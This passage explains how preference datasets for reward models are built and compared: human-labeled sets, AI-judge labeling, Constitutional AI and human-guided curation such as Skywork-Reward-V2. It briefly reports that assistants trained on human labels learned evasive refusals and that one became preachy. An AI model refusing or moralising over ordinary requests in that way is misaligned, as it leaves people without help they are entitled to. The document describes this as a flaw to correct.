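| Skywork-Reward | About 80,000 | 73.6 | 64.9 |

On both tests, training on HelpSteer2-Preference gave better results than training the same starting model on a dataset about nine times as large. This is the best direct evidence for small human-labeled sets.

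The table also shows that pooling can hurt even within one carefully run project. Training on all of HelpSteer3 gave worse results on both tests than training on either of its two main parts. The two parts also taught different habits. When a short correct answer was paired with a long wrong one, the model trained on the English parts chose correctly 59.8% of the time, and the model trained on other languages 78.3%. The annotators for the other languages came from a different company and judged more cautiously, and two groups can follow different standards even if each is consistent.

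Careful labels can also teach a model different criteria from those a test uses. A model trained only on HelpSteer3's code comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because their annotators had to consider comments and coding style, while JudgeBench checks only whether the code works.

### Keeping 80,000 pairs out of 378,000

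A team can also make a small dataset by selecting from existing ones, which costs much less than hiring annotators. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets. About 93% came from the four Magpie sets, in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. The team worried that these pairs would drown out the rest.

Each Magpie pair came with scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM. The team ranked the pairs by the average score of their two answers and kept the top 30% in mathematics and in coding, and the top 10% of the rest. But ArmoRM often rated an 8-billion-parameter model's answers above those of 70-billion-parameter models, which the team took to be a bias. They subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from the older large model's scores so that the order matched their expectations.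 They also filtered a safety dataset, keeping only the prompts designed to trick a model, because an early version of their reward model already handled the ordinary ones well.

This left 81,973 pairs. People had labeled only about 17% of them, ArmoRM 73%, and GPT-4 the rest. The dataset's success is therefore evidence for selection, but little evidence about human labels. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on it also held first place on RewardBench in October 2024, and an updated version averaged 71.2 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as NVIDIA's much larger model. Many others copied the approach, but Liu and colleagues later found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores are not 16 independent confirmations.

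### Measuring what each pair teaches

ArmoRM's scores measure how good the answers look, which may differ from how much a model learns by comparing them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tried to measure the second quantity directly. The exact method would be to retrain the model without a given pair and see how its loss changes on a validation set, a group of pairs kept out of training. Doing this for every pair would take thousands of training runs, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

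influence of a pair = (gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the pair's loss)

A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. When the gradients of a preference pair's loss and the validation loss point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss. The step raises the validation loss if the gradients point in opposite directions.

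Zhang and colleagues computed the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback training pairs on 3,000 validation pairs, then sorted the training pairs by influence into three equal groups. They continued training two small language models, of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on each group separately. The loss on 300 separate test pairs rose with the low-influence group and fell steadily with the middle group. With the high-influence group, it fell at first and then rose again, as the models became very confident about a few pairs and less confident about many others. The researchers reason that the validation labels are imperfect, so the pairs that match them most closely are not the best guide to what people want.

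Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours for the larger of the two models. For bigger experiments, the team used two substitutes that together took five minutes. One is how much lower a pair's loss is under a model trained on the validation set, and the other is the gap between the current model's scores for the pair's two responses. The team kept pairs that fell in the middle range on both.

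They tested this on five models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters, keeping between 52% and 64% of the data. An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to say which answer is better, compared each trained model with its starting point. The win rate was on average 13.58% higher than with all the data. That is a relative gain, so it looks smaller in percentage points. These are my averages over the four test sets for Llama-3.1-8B, trained with DPO:

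| Training pairs | Average win rate over the starting model, % |
|---|---|
| All | 77.8 |
| A random 64% | 75.0 |
| The 64% chosen by GPT-4's scores | 81.6 |
| The 64% in the middle range on both measures | 86.6 |

The pairs that the method discarded still had some value. A Llama model trained only on them beat its starting point 61% to 64% of the time on the three reported test sets.

The method chose different pairs for different models, though the selections overlapped more within a model family than across families. A pair can help one model and harm another, so a single small dataset may not suit every model. The experiment also used GPT-4's labels and trained policies directly, without a reward model. The results support using fewer pairs, but they don't show that people should label them.

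### One recipe, 39 datasets

The broadest comparison comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Liu and colleagues trained the same reward model separately on each of 39 open preference datasets, and once on all of them combined. The table shows some of the results. "Arena votes" measures how well the model predicts Chatbot Arena users' choices, and the average covers all seven benchmarks.

| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Arena votes | Average of seven |
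|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B preference mix (the best single set) | 84.2 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 69.4 |
| All datasets combined | 79.5 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | 87.2 | 70.4 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 66.3 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 74.5 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 61.7 |

Training on all 39 datasets combined costs far more than training on the best single set, and it gave no improvement. The half-point drop is too small to show that pooling does harm, since models that the same team trained on three comparable samples of other data differed by up to 0.6 points. The result counts against indiscriminate pooling but not against all mixing, since at least seven of the ten best "single" sets are themselves mixtures of several sources.

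The model trained on Arena votes was the best at predicting other Arena votes, as expected, since the training and test data come from the same website. It did poorly on RM-Bench, where the better answer is the correct one regardless of style. A model trained on a smaller set of 55,000 Arena votes showed the same pattern, scoring 67.1 on Arena votes and 55.6 on RM-Bench. A model can therefore learn little about correctness even from many genuine human labels.

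The results also weaken the claim that a small human-labeled set is enough. HelpSteer2 beat the combined data on RewardBench, the benchmark NVIDIA first used to make its case, but scored lower on all six other benchmarks, by 6.9 points on average. HelpSteer3, which has more pairs and covers more subjects, narrowed that gap to 2.0 points but still scored slightly below UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

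HelpSteer2 did much better in NVIDIA's own comparison, where it beat the 80,000 Skywork pairs. This may be because NVIDIA used a 70-billion-parameter model, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 models have at most 8 billion, and a larger model may need fewer examples. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because in the WorldPM experiments even a 72-billion-parameter model did much better with RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs than with HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 is entirely in English and contains almost no code, and careful labeling can't make up for subjects that a dataset leaves out. A dataset can also be both large and carefully checked. The 26 million curated pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2 produced a better reward model than any of the 39 sets.

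## The case for letting AI systems give the labels

Other researchers replace the human labeler with an LLM judge and train the reward model on its choices, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its supporters argue that a judge is cheap and fast, applies the same standard to every pair, and can follow rules a developer has written. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) adds that the labels improve as the judges become more capable.

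Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that open models can write and label a pair for one to two cents, while a human-labeled pair costs about $1.30. They also had their AI judge label each pair 32 times. On average, 92% of its votes went the same way on pairs about general helpfulness, and 88% on pairs of summaries. Two of its votes on the same pair of summaries therefore matched at least about 79% of the time, while two people agree about three-quarters of the time.

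Different AI judges can also agree closely. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one language model compared pairs of answers to legal questions, and three others then judged the same pairs. The answer judged better stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs and switched in 1.2%. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

### How a language model labels a pair

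The judge's prompt sets out the criteria and the form of the verdict. A typical one, from *TrustJudge* (2025), lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Its instructions are to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) got more information out of each judgment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They ended the prompt just before the verdict and recorded the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next word. They then swapped the two answers and asked again, because judges tend to favor one position. If answer A gets a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is the average, 0.6. Researchers still judge pairs in both orders, for example in *PrivacyAlign* (2026).

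The 0.6 is a soft label, while a hard label would record only that A won. With the soft label, the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair becomes

loss = −0.6 × ln P(A preferred to B) − 0.4 × ln P(B preferred to A)

As with the split vote on the wedding post, the loss is lowest at a modest score gap, here 0.41. Soft labels therefore preserve the judge's uncertainty about close pairs, whereas a single human vote records only which answer was chosen. They are useful only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning the answers it gives a 70% chance of being better are better about 70% of the time.

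Many developers ask the judge to reason in writing before its verdict. The reasoning usually states which response is better, so the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1 even when the two responses are close in quality. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) solved this by limiting these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the reward model was never trained toward a score gap above 0.41. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

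Lee and colleagues tested how the prompt's wording affected an AI labeler's agreement with human labels on pairs of summaries. A bare question gave 76.1% agreement, detailed criteria raised it to 77.4%, and written reasoning raised it to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed criteria lowered it to 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 randomly varied lines of reasoning also lowered agreement, to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much the reasoning varied.

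Lee and colleagues note that the judge's 78% agreement with human labelers compares well with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the same dataset. However, they tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeler was very confident, and people also agree more often on easy pairs, so the judge was probably somewhat worse than a second person.

Developers can also combine several models. *TaP* (2025) used at least five language models to label each pair. The models compared the two answers directly instead of grading each one separately, which cost more but gave more precise labels.

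### Written principles in place of labelers

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this kind of AI feedback in 2022. They wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests without using any human labels about harm. They replaced those labels with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticized each answer according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. When asked for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, the assistant first recommended an app, then rewrote its answer to advise against the idea and mention the legal risk. The team trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

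In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another language model chose the less harmful one. Each choice followed a randomly drawn principle, such as picking what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. This produced 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons. The team trained a single reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels.

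Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. But the two kinds of labels followed different rules. The people who labeled the earlier data often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and the assistant trained on human labels learned from that data. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal. The result is therefore weak evidence that a language model recognizes harm better than people do.

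Written rules can be easier to revise and inspect than human labels. A team that changes its mind about evasive answers has to collect new human labels, but it can get new AI labels by editing a sentence and running the judge again. When too much training made their assistant preachy and inclined to tell users they were "valid, valued, and cared for", Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. Anyone can also read their 16 principles, whereas nobody can summarize tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc, and recommend that a wider group of people write future ones.

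### The same pairs with human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels directly in 2023, which Constitutional AI had not done. They had the language model PaLM 2 Large relabel the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, along with the pairs in Anthropic's helpful and harmless sets. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a small policy, and asked people to judge the policies' outputs.

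| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When people compared the two policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. In the third task, the starting model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. Humans and the AI labeled the same pairs, so the experiment isolates the effect of the labels better than most comparisons of whole datasets do.

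Reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels when tested on held-out human labels. The gap was 5 percentage points for summaries, 8 for helpful dialogue and 2 for harmless dialogue. People evidently didn't notice this difference in the finished assistants.

These are results from an early generation of models, and the prices are out of date too. Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of an AI label from what GPT-4 then charged. Each judgment used 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and they made two judgments per pair:

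2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

A human label would have cost about $0.67, at 11 cents for every 50 words read. By 2026, Banerjee and colleagues were spending one to two cents per comparison, which covered writing the prompt and both answers as well as labeling them.

Lee and colleagues also found that larger labeling models matched human preferences more often. On summaries, agreement was 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the next size and 78.0% for the largest. Even so, when the smallest model labeled the data for training a policy of its own size, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

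In another test, the team dropped the preference pairs and the reward model. Instead, the small judge graded each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy was training. People preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model and labels from the same judge. A developer that has the compute to run the judge throughout training may not need a preference dataset.

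### How UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture turn ratings into pairs

Lee and colleagues relabeled existing pairs, whereas Cui and colleagues built a new dataset, starting with 63,967 prompts from six public collections. They assembled a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones, and had four chosen at random answer each prompt. The pool included strong and weak models from the same family, so that a reward model couldn't learn to associate one family's writing style with good answers.

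GPT-4 then rated the 255,864 answers. It graded the four answers to each prompt together, giving each a score from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its instructions described what each score meant and required it to explain its ratings. In each pair, the answer with the higher average score counted as better. Four answers make six pairs per prompt, or about 384,000 in total. The final dataset has 340,025 pairs, presumably because the rest were ties.

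Cui and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on these pairs on four sets of human preferences. It chose the preferred answer 66.8% of the time on average. Adding about 410,000 human comparisons to the training data, almost half of them forum votes, raised the average to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came on the three tests that shared sources with the added comparisons. On the fourth test, from a source that neither model had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

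*Tulu 3* (2024) adapts this recipe for the open Tülu 3 models. The team drew prompts from its own earlier training data, from real users' conversations with chatbots and from UltraFeedback, and added explicit constraints to some of them. Four models answered each prompt, in some cases including the model the team was about to train. GPT-4o rated the answers on the same four aspects. The team took the answer with the highest average rating as the better one and picked the worse one at random from those with lower averages. This rule yields one pair per prompt, while UltraFeedback yields up to six.

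The final mixture had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Almost 20,000 of the smaller model's pairs needed no judge, because GPT-4o had loosened one requirement in each prompt and the team used the answer to the looser prompt as the worse answer to the original. The team trained the policies directly on the mixture with DPO.

The choice of judge made little difference. Five language models labeled answers to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the policies trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across a dozen tests. Policies also did better when trained on new answers and labels for the prompts from three existing datasets, including the human-labeled HelpSteer2, than when trained on the original datasets. The new answers probably explain some of that gain, since one of the three datasets, UltraFeedback, already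 had AI labels.

Besides having AI judges label pairs, developers now use them to evaluate models and to grade answers against written rubrics during training, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

### What a fixed budget buys

Tests with equal numbers of human and AI labels ignore the main advantage of AI labels, their low price. Banerjee and colleagues therefore spent the same amount on each kind of data. For $1,000, they could buy 769 human-labeled pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones about general helpfulness. An open 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic prompts and answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model labeled them. The team trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, first to imitate the preferred answers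 and then with DPO. An LLM judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

Synthetic pairs produced most of their improvement within the first few hundred dollars. After that the results leveled off, and one of the three models got worse. Human pairs from HelpSteer3 had hardly any effect up to $1,000. At $13,000, which paid for 10,000 pairs, they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human pairs never matched synthetic ones. A Llama model trained on $13,000 of human pairs won 59% of its comparisons, while the best version trained on synthetic pairs won 72%.

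The leveling off is evidence against simply collecting more data. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that each new pair added less information than the last because one model had written all the answers and one judge had labeled them. If they are right, spending more on the same model and judge would not help much.

The experiment compares whole datasets, so the labels may not explain the difference. The synthetic answers came from a modern assistant, and the models learned to imitate them before DPO began. The synthetic helpfulness data also copied the structure of the Anthropic dataset that supplied the test prompts, while HelpSteer3 did not. The price of human data is also uncertain. The $1.30 figure comes from an older project with crowdworkers, and HelpSteer3 would probably cost much more to replace because three to five qualified people judged each pair.

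The LLM judge used for the final comparison may also have introduced errors. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions for each task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80%. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60%.

Combining the two kinds of data did not help. The team spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on the other kind, and the Llama model won only 52% to 56% of its summary comparisons. Lee and colleagues had also found no improvement from adding AI labels to human labels for summaries.

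### Where judges and people disagree

The main objection to AI labeling is that the reward model also learns the AI judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe training on AI labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behavior. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines a judge as biased when its probability of preferring the first answer in a pair differs from the probability that a person would. If 60% of people would choose an answer but the judge chooses it 40% of the time, more labels from that judge will only bring the reward model's estimate closer to 40%.

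Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning could then amplify the bias. They recommend treating the judgments of trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

People's choices can contain information that strong AI judges lack. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's comparisons of different ways to place ads in a chatbot's answers. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted these choices less well than every other judge tested, including leading commercial models. After training on the human comparisons, it predicted them significantly better than all the others. It had the advantage of learning from the same kind of comparisons it was tested on, but providing that advantage is the purpose of collecting human labels. The other models had only their general knowledge of what readers find intrusive.

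AI judges can also be wrong about facts. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on coding, mathematics and logic questions with those of three people. GPT-4 called fewer ties than the people and more losses for Cui and colleagues' model. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the human verdicts.

Developers can remove some errors by keeping only the pairs on which several AI judges agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had three language models compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences and discarded every pair on which they disagreed. Four people then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI label for 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. Even the unanimous AI judges therefore disagreed with the human consensus on more than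 a fifth of those pairs. Like the filter for HelpSteer2-Preference, this one also removes close cases.

### Judges that reason and check facts

Supporters of AI labeling reply that developers can build better judges. One approach is to train a model to reason about two answers before judging them, as with DeepSeek-GRM, J1 and RM-R1. These judges can label pairs for a conventional reward model, but training them also requires labeled pairs.

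*RightDiff* (2026) pooled about 109,000 such pairs from sources including the Skywork-Reward collection, human comparisons from HelpSteer3, and programs paired with copies containing deliberate bugs. It used 50,000 of them to teach the judge the format for its reasoning and verdict. For reinforcement learning it used only 5,000 pairs, each of which the judge got right in two to six out of eight attempts. Pairs that the judge always or never gets right would presumably teach it little at this stage, because every attempt earns the same reward. A judge trained this way still depends on earlier labels, but the labels for the program pairs are correct by construction.

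Another approach is to let the judge look things up. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges web search and a program that runs code. To test fact-checking, they generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer of each pair. Their system split both answers into individual claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and gave the results to the judge before it chose between the answers.

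GPT-4o compared pairs of answers in which one had errors inserted. With a simple prompt, it picked the answer without them 63% of the time, and adding fact-checking by web search raised this to 81%. With a more elaborate prompt, which told it to write its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without tools and 80% with them, so better instructions alone gave most of the improvement that web search did. Three people who judged the same pairs were right about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie, so the best AI labels were slightly more accurate than the human ones. Across factual, coding and mathematical tasks, the tools helped in many cases but not all.

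Web search can settle whether a date is right, but not whether readers will find an ad annoying. The same limit applies to people's comparisons of websites built by a model. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) had an AI system use each website first, then gave the judge a record of what happened. The record provides evidence about which buttons work, which may not be obvious from the code alone. But the paper also found that a reward model trained on enough human comparisons of such websites can predict people's preferences more accurately than a general-purpose judge, and at a lower running cost.

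## The case for people guiding AI labeling

A fourth view is that people should carefully judge a limited number of pairs to establish what counts as a better answer, and models should apply that standard to millions of others. Supporters agree that only models can label data on this scale, but they doubt that an LLM judge will apply the right standard without human guidance. They therefore want each human label to influence many AI labels.

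The main test of this idea is *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and named the collection SynPref-40M. In over 99% of the pairs, language models had written the prompt, the answers or both. The team first tried generating new answers to the collected prompts but could not afford it at this scale. The pairs they collected already had labels, so the team mostly had to decide whether to keep, reverse or drop each one.

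### Describing each pair before judging it

In the first stage, before anyone judged a pair, language models recorded five attributes of it: the kind of task, whether the preference was objective or a matter of taste, how controversial it was, what a good answer would need, and a short guideline for choosing between the two answers. For the wedding post, the guideline might be to check for claims the woman never made before comparing how much each summary covers, which could have settled the four-to-three split.

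People checked the attributes of 500 pairs. They accepted 96% of the task categories, 91% of the controversy ratings and 87% of the objectivity judgments, and rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average. The guidelines matter most because they define "better" for each pair. A model drafted them, so the standard was not purely human, but annotators corrected the attributes as well as the labels for pairs in the human-verified set.

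The annotators began with the 80,000 pairs that the same team had selected in 2024. They took objective and uncontroversial pairs first and discarded any pair when they couldn't tell which answer was better. About three-quarters of the pairs counted as objective, and a similar share as uncontroversial. To save the annotators time on the objective pairs, a language model first marked each answer correct or incorrect. The annotators still read the answers and made the final choice, but they often saw the model's label first, and some may have deferred to it.

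### Eight rounds of finding weak spots

The team then repeated a three-step cycle eight times. In the first step, they trained a reward model on the AI-labeled pairs collected so far and tested it on the human-verified pairs.

In the second step, they looked for more pairs like those the reward model had found difficult. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer that people judged better. The number of similar pairs to fetch from the unchecked pool is

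k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, the formula gives 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which rounds up to 3 pairs. It gives 1 pair at 0.95 and 4 pairs at 0.51. If the model is wrong, it gives 8. The search therefore adds more data around the model's mistakes, though even easy cases usually add one pair. It compares prompts and attributes but not answers, so a mistake about a database query brings in other questions about databases, whatever was wrong with the answers.

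In the third step, LLM judges labeled the new pairs. For each pair, a second search found similar pairs in the human-verified set, and the judges were given up to eight of these, with their labels and attributes, before deciding. Each judge labeled each pair several times. The team combined these labels into one vote per judge, then combined the votes across judges so that no single model's bias would dominate.

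A human label can correct one pair, show where the reward model is weak, and serve as an example for judges working on similar pairs. About a million pairs had gone through this process by the end of the eight rounds.

### Filtering the other millions

Having judges examine all of the remaining pairs would have cost too much, so Liu and colleagues filtered them with two reward models. One was the best model from the eight rounds, and the other was trained only on the human-verified pairs. They call the second the "gold" reward model, but unlike the reference reward model of Gao and colleagues, it can be wrong.

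No person took part in this second stage. A pair passed if the human-trained model and either the other reward model or the LLM judges agreed with its original label. The judges, again given human-verified examples, evaluated only the pairs where the best model from the eight rounds disagreed with the label. About 5 million pairs passed without any new description or AI label.

The team kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. It trained its main reward models on the pairs it kept. For one experimental model, it also added pairs from the discarded set with their labels reversed, which raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The best earlier open reward model averaged 73.8, although it had 70 billion parameters and this one had 8 billion.

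### What the human labels added

Most experiments on the method used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than one trained on the small starting set. The team also found that pooling 39 public datasets gave no improvement over the best single one. In WorldPM, 15 million forum votes did help, but those votes came from people on one well-moderated site, while the Skywork pool mixes dozens of sources and is mostly text written by models.

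Curated pairs were far more useful. During training on the curated version, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model after 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the data. Those pairs came out of the full process, and their quality also depended on the human-verified pairs behind the filters and the judges' examples, so the result doesn't mean a team could do as well by buying 290,000 ordinary labels.

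The team repeated a single round in several versions to see which part of the process mattered. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-verified pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with judging without them. That is a smaller gain than direct human checking gave, but it takes very little extra work once the human labels exist.

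A separate experiment varied how much help the annotators had:

| Curation of the new pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 71.0 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| People who also saw the AI-written attributes | 72.1 |
| People following the full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The three groups of pairs were different samples, and models trained on them before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgment is within the noise. People made a clear difference only when they had AI-written guidelines and tools, so these results support human judgment with AI assistance much more than human judgment alone. The experiment did not include LLM judges using the same tools without a person, so some of the 3.2-point gain may come from the tools. Findeis and colleagues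 found that web search and running code can make AI judges more accurate too.

Liu and colleagues also ran all eight rounds without human guidance. In this version a reward model and LLM judges did the filtering, and the judges saw no human-verified examples. The table shows the average scores after the eighth round, before the large-scale filtering.

| Training data | Pairs that passed | Those plus rejected pairs with reversed labels |
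|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filter | 72.2 | – |
| Filtered by AI alone | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Part of the gap the paper emphasizes, between 83 and roughly 74, comes from the reversed pairs. When both methods just drop the rejected pairs, human guidance adds 4.8 points.

In the right-hand column, the human-guided process gained 4.0 points from reversing the labels it had rejected, and the AI-only process gained 0.3. Reversing a label helps if the original was wrong and does harm if it was right, so the AI-only filter was probably rejecting many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

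### Whether stronger judges would close the gap

The AI-only result depends on which language models act as judges. Liu and colleagues tested their judges directly on the seven benchmarks by combining the verdicts of every language model they had used. The combined verdicts averaged 86.0, slightly above the 85.8 of the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. It is odd that judges this accurate produce a reward model that scores only 74 when they filter the data without human help.

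One explanation is that one answer is clearly better in most benchmark pairs, but often not in pairs from public datasets. In some of these, a user asks a vague question and both answers request clarification in slightly different words. A judge needs a standard for such cases, and examples can supply it. The benchmark results partly fit this explanation. The committee beat the reward model by 6 and 8 points on two tests of correctness, but the reward model did better on the other five, including one that measures agreement with Chatbot Arena users (77.3% to 75.7%).

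Another explanation is that the judges improved during the project. The early rounds relied on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and models that could search the web joined only in the final stage. The committee included both groups. Liu and colleagues say they could not afford to run automatic curation at scale with the strongest reasoning models, and leave open whether such models would need human guidance.

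Judges have since caught up on some benchmarks, so a good benchmark score no longer requires millions of human-guided labels. *Skill-RM* (2026) uses a 27-billion-parameter language model as a judge and gives it evaluation instructions in the form of an agent "skill". It averaged 86.2 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 85.6 and a 122-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.1. The Skywork model still takes much less compute to run, since it is less than a third the size of the smaller judge and returns a score without writing any text.

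### How often people agree with the filters

A filter made of reward models could spread its own biases through the dataset. To check for this, Liu and colleagues asked people to judge random samples of the pairs the filter had kept and the pairs it had reversed. They also tried filters made from their older reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which people agreed with each filter's decision.

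| Reward model used as the filter | Kept pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models combined | 71 | 60 |
| Best model from the eight rounds | 78 | 79 |
| Model trained only on human-verified pairs | 84 | 88 |
| The last two combined | 86 | 92 |

Most of the improvement came from the model trained only on human-verified pairs. This is good evidence for the central claim, because that model applied the annotators' standard to pairs no person had seen. Combining the two older models was no better than using the stronger one alone, so having two filters was not enough to improve the results.

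The public labels also appear to have been poor. If people agree with 86% of the 26 million kept labels and 8% of the 14 million rejected ones, they agree with only about 59% of the original labels, compared with 50% for random labels. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the sampled pairs were typical of the whole collection. But labels this poor would explain why adding uncurated pairs did so little.

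Agreement of 86% is higher than the usual three-quarters between two people. The filter presumably removed many close cases, and the annotators worked from shared guidelines. Even so, people would reverse about one in seven of the labels that passed the filter.

A second agreement test is harder to interpret. The team had different methods relabel the human-verified pairs and counted how often the results matched the existing labels:

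| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

In these figures, AI judges guided by people matched the reference labels more often than people did. But those labels came from people working with AI tools, so a method that combines people and AI was likely to match them best. People without tools may have differed from the labels because they made mistakes, or because the AI assistance had shifted the original annotators' choices. The examples given to the judges also came from the same human-verified set as the test pairs.

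The reward model's agreement with people on held-out pairs is a somewhat better guide. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model matched people's choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The team also built this test set, so the result shows that the model learned the team's standard, but not how many other people share it.

### The same data in different base models

The score of 85.8 came from training Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, on the same 26 million pairs, and it averaged 79.3. The gap was much wider on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the Llama version chose correctly 86.5% of the time and the Qwen version 70.1%.

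This 6.5-point difference is larger than the 4.8 points that human guidance added in the eight-round experiment, so comparing a new dataset with SynPref-40M requires using the same base model. The benefit of the data doesn't depend on Llama, though. A model based on Gemma 2 9B reached 82.8, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2, more than the previous leader, which has 70 billion.

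High scores on so many benchmarks could mean that test questions had leaked into the training data. The team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. It later searched the prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five, had a language model examine the matches, and found no real overlap. Any leaked questions would also have been available to the Qwen version, so they are less likely to explain the Llama version's lead.

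The order of the two models reversed in a test that another team designed. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) used language models to write four answers to the same request in different styles, then to rewrite the request four times so that each version called for a different one of the answers. One version about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. No answer is best for every user, so a reward model has to score answers by how well they fit the request.

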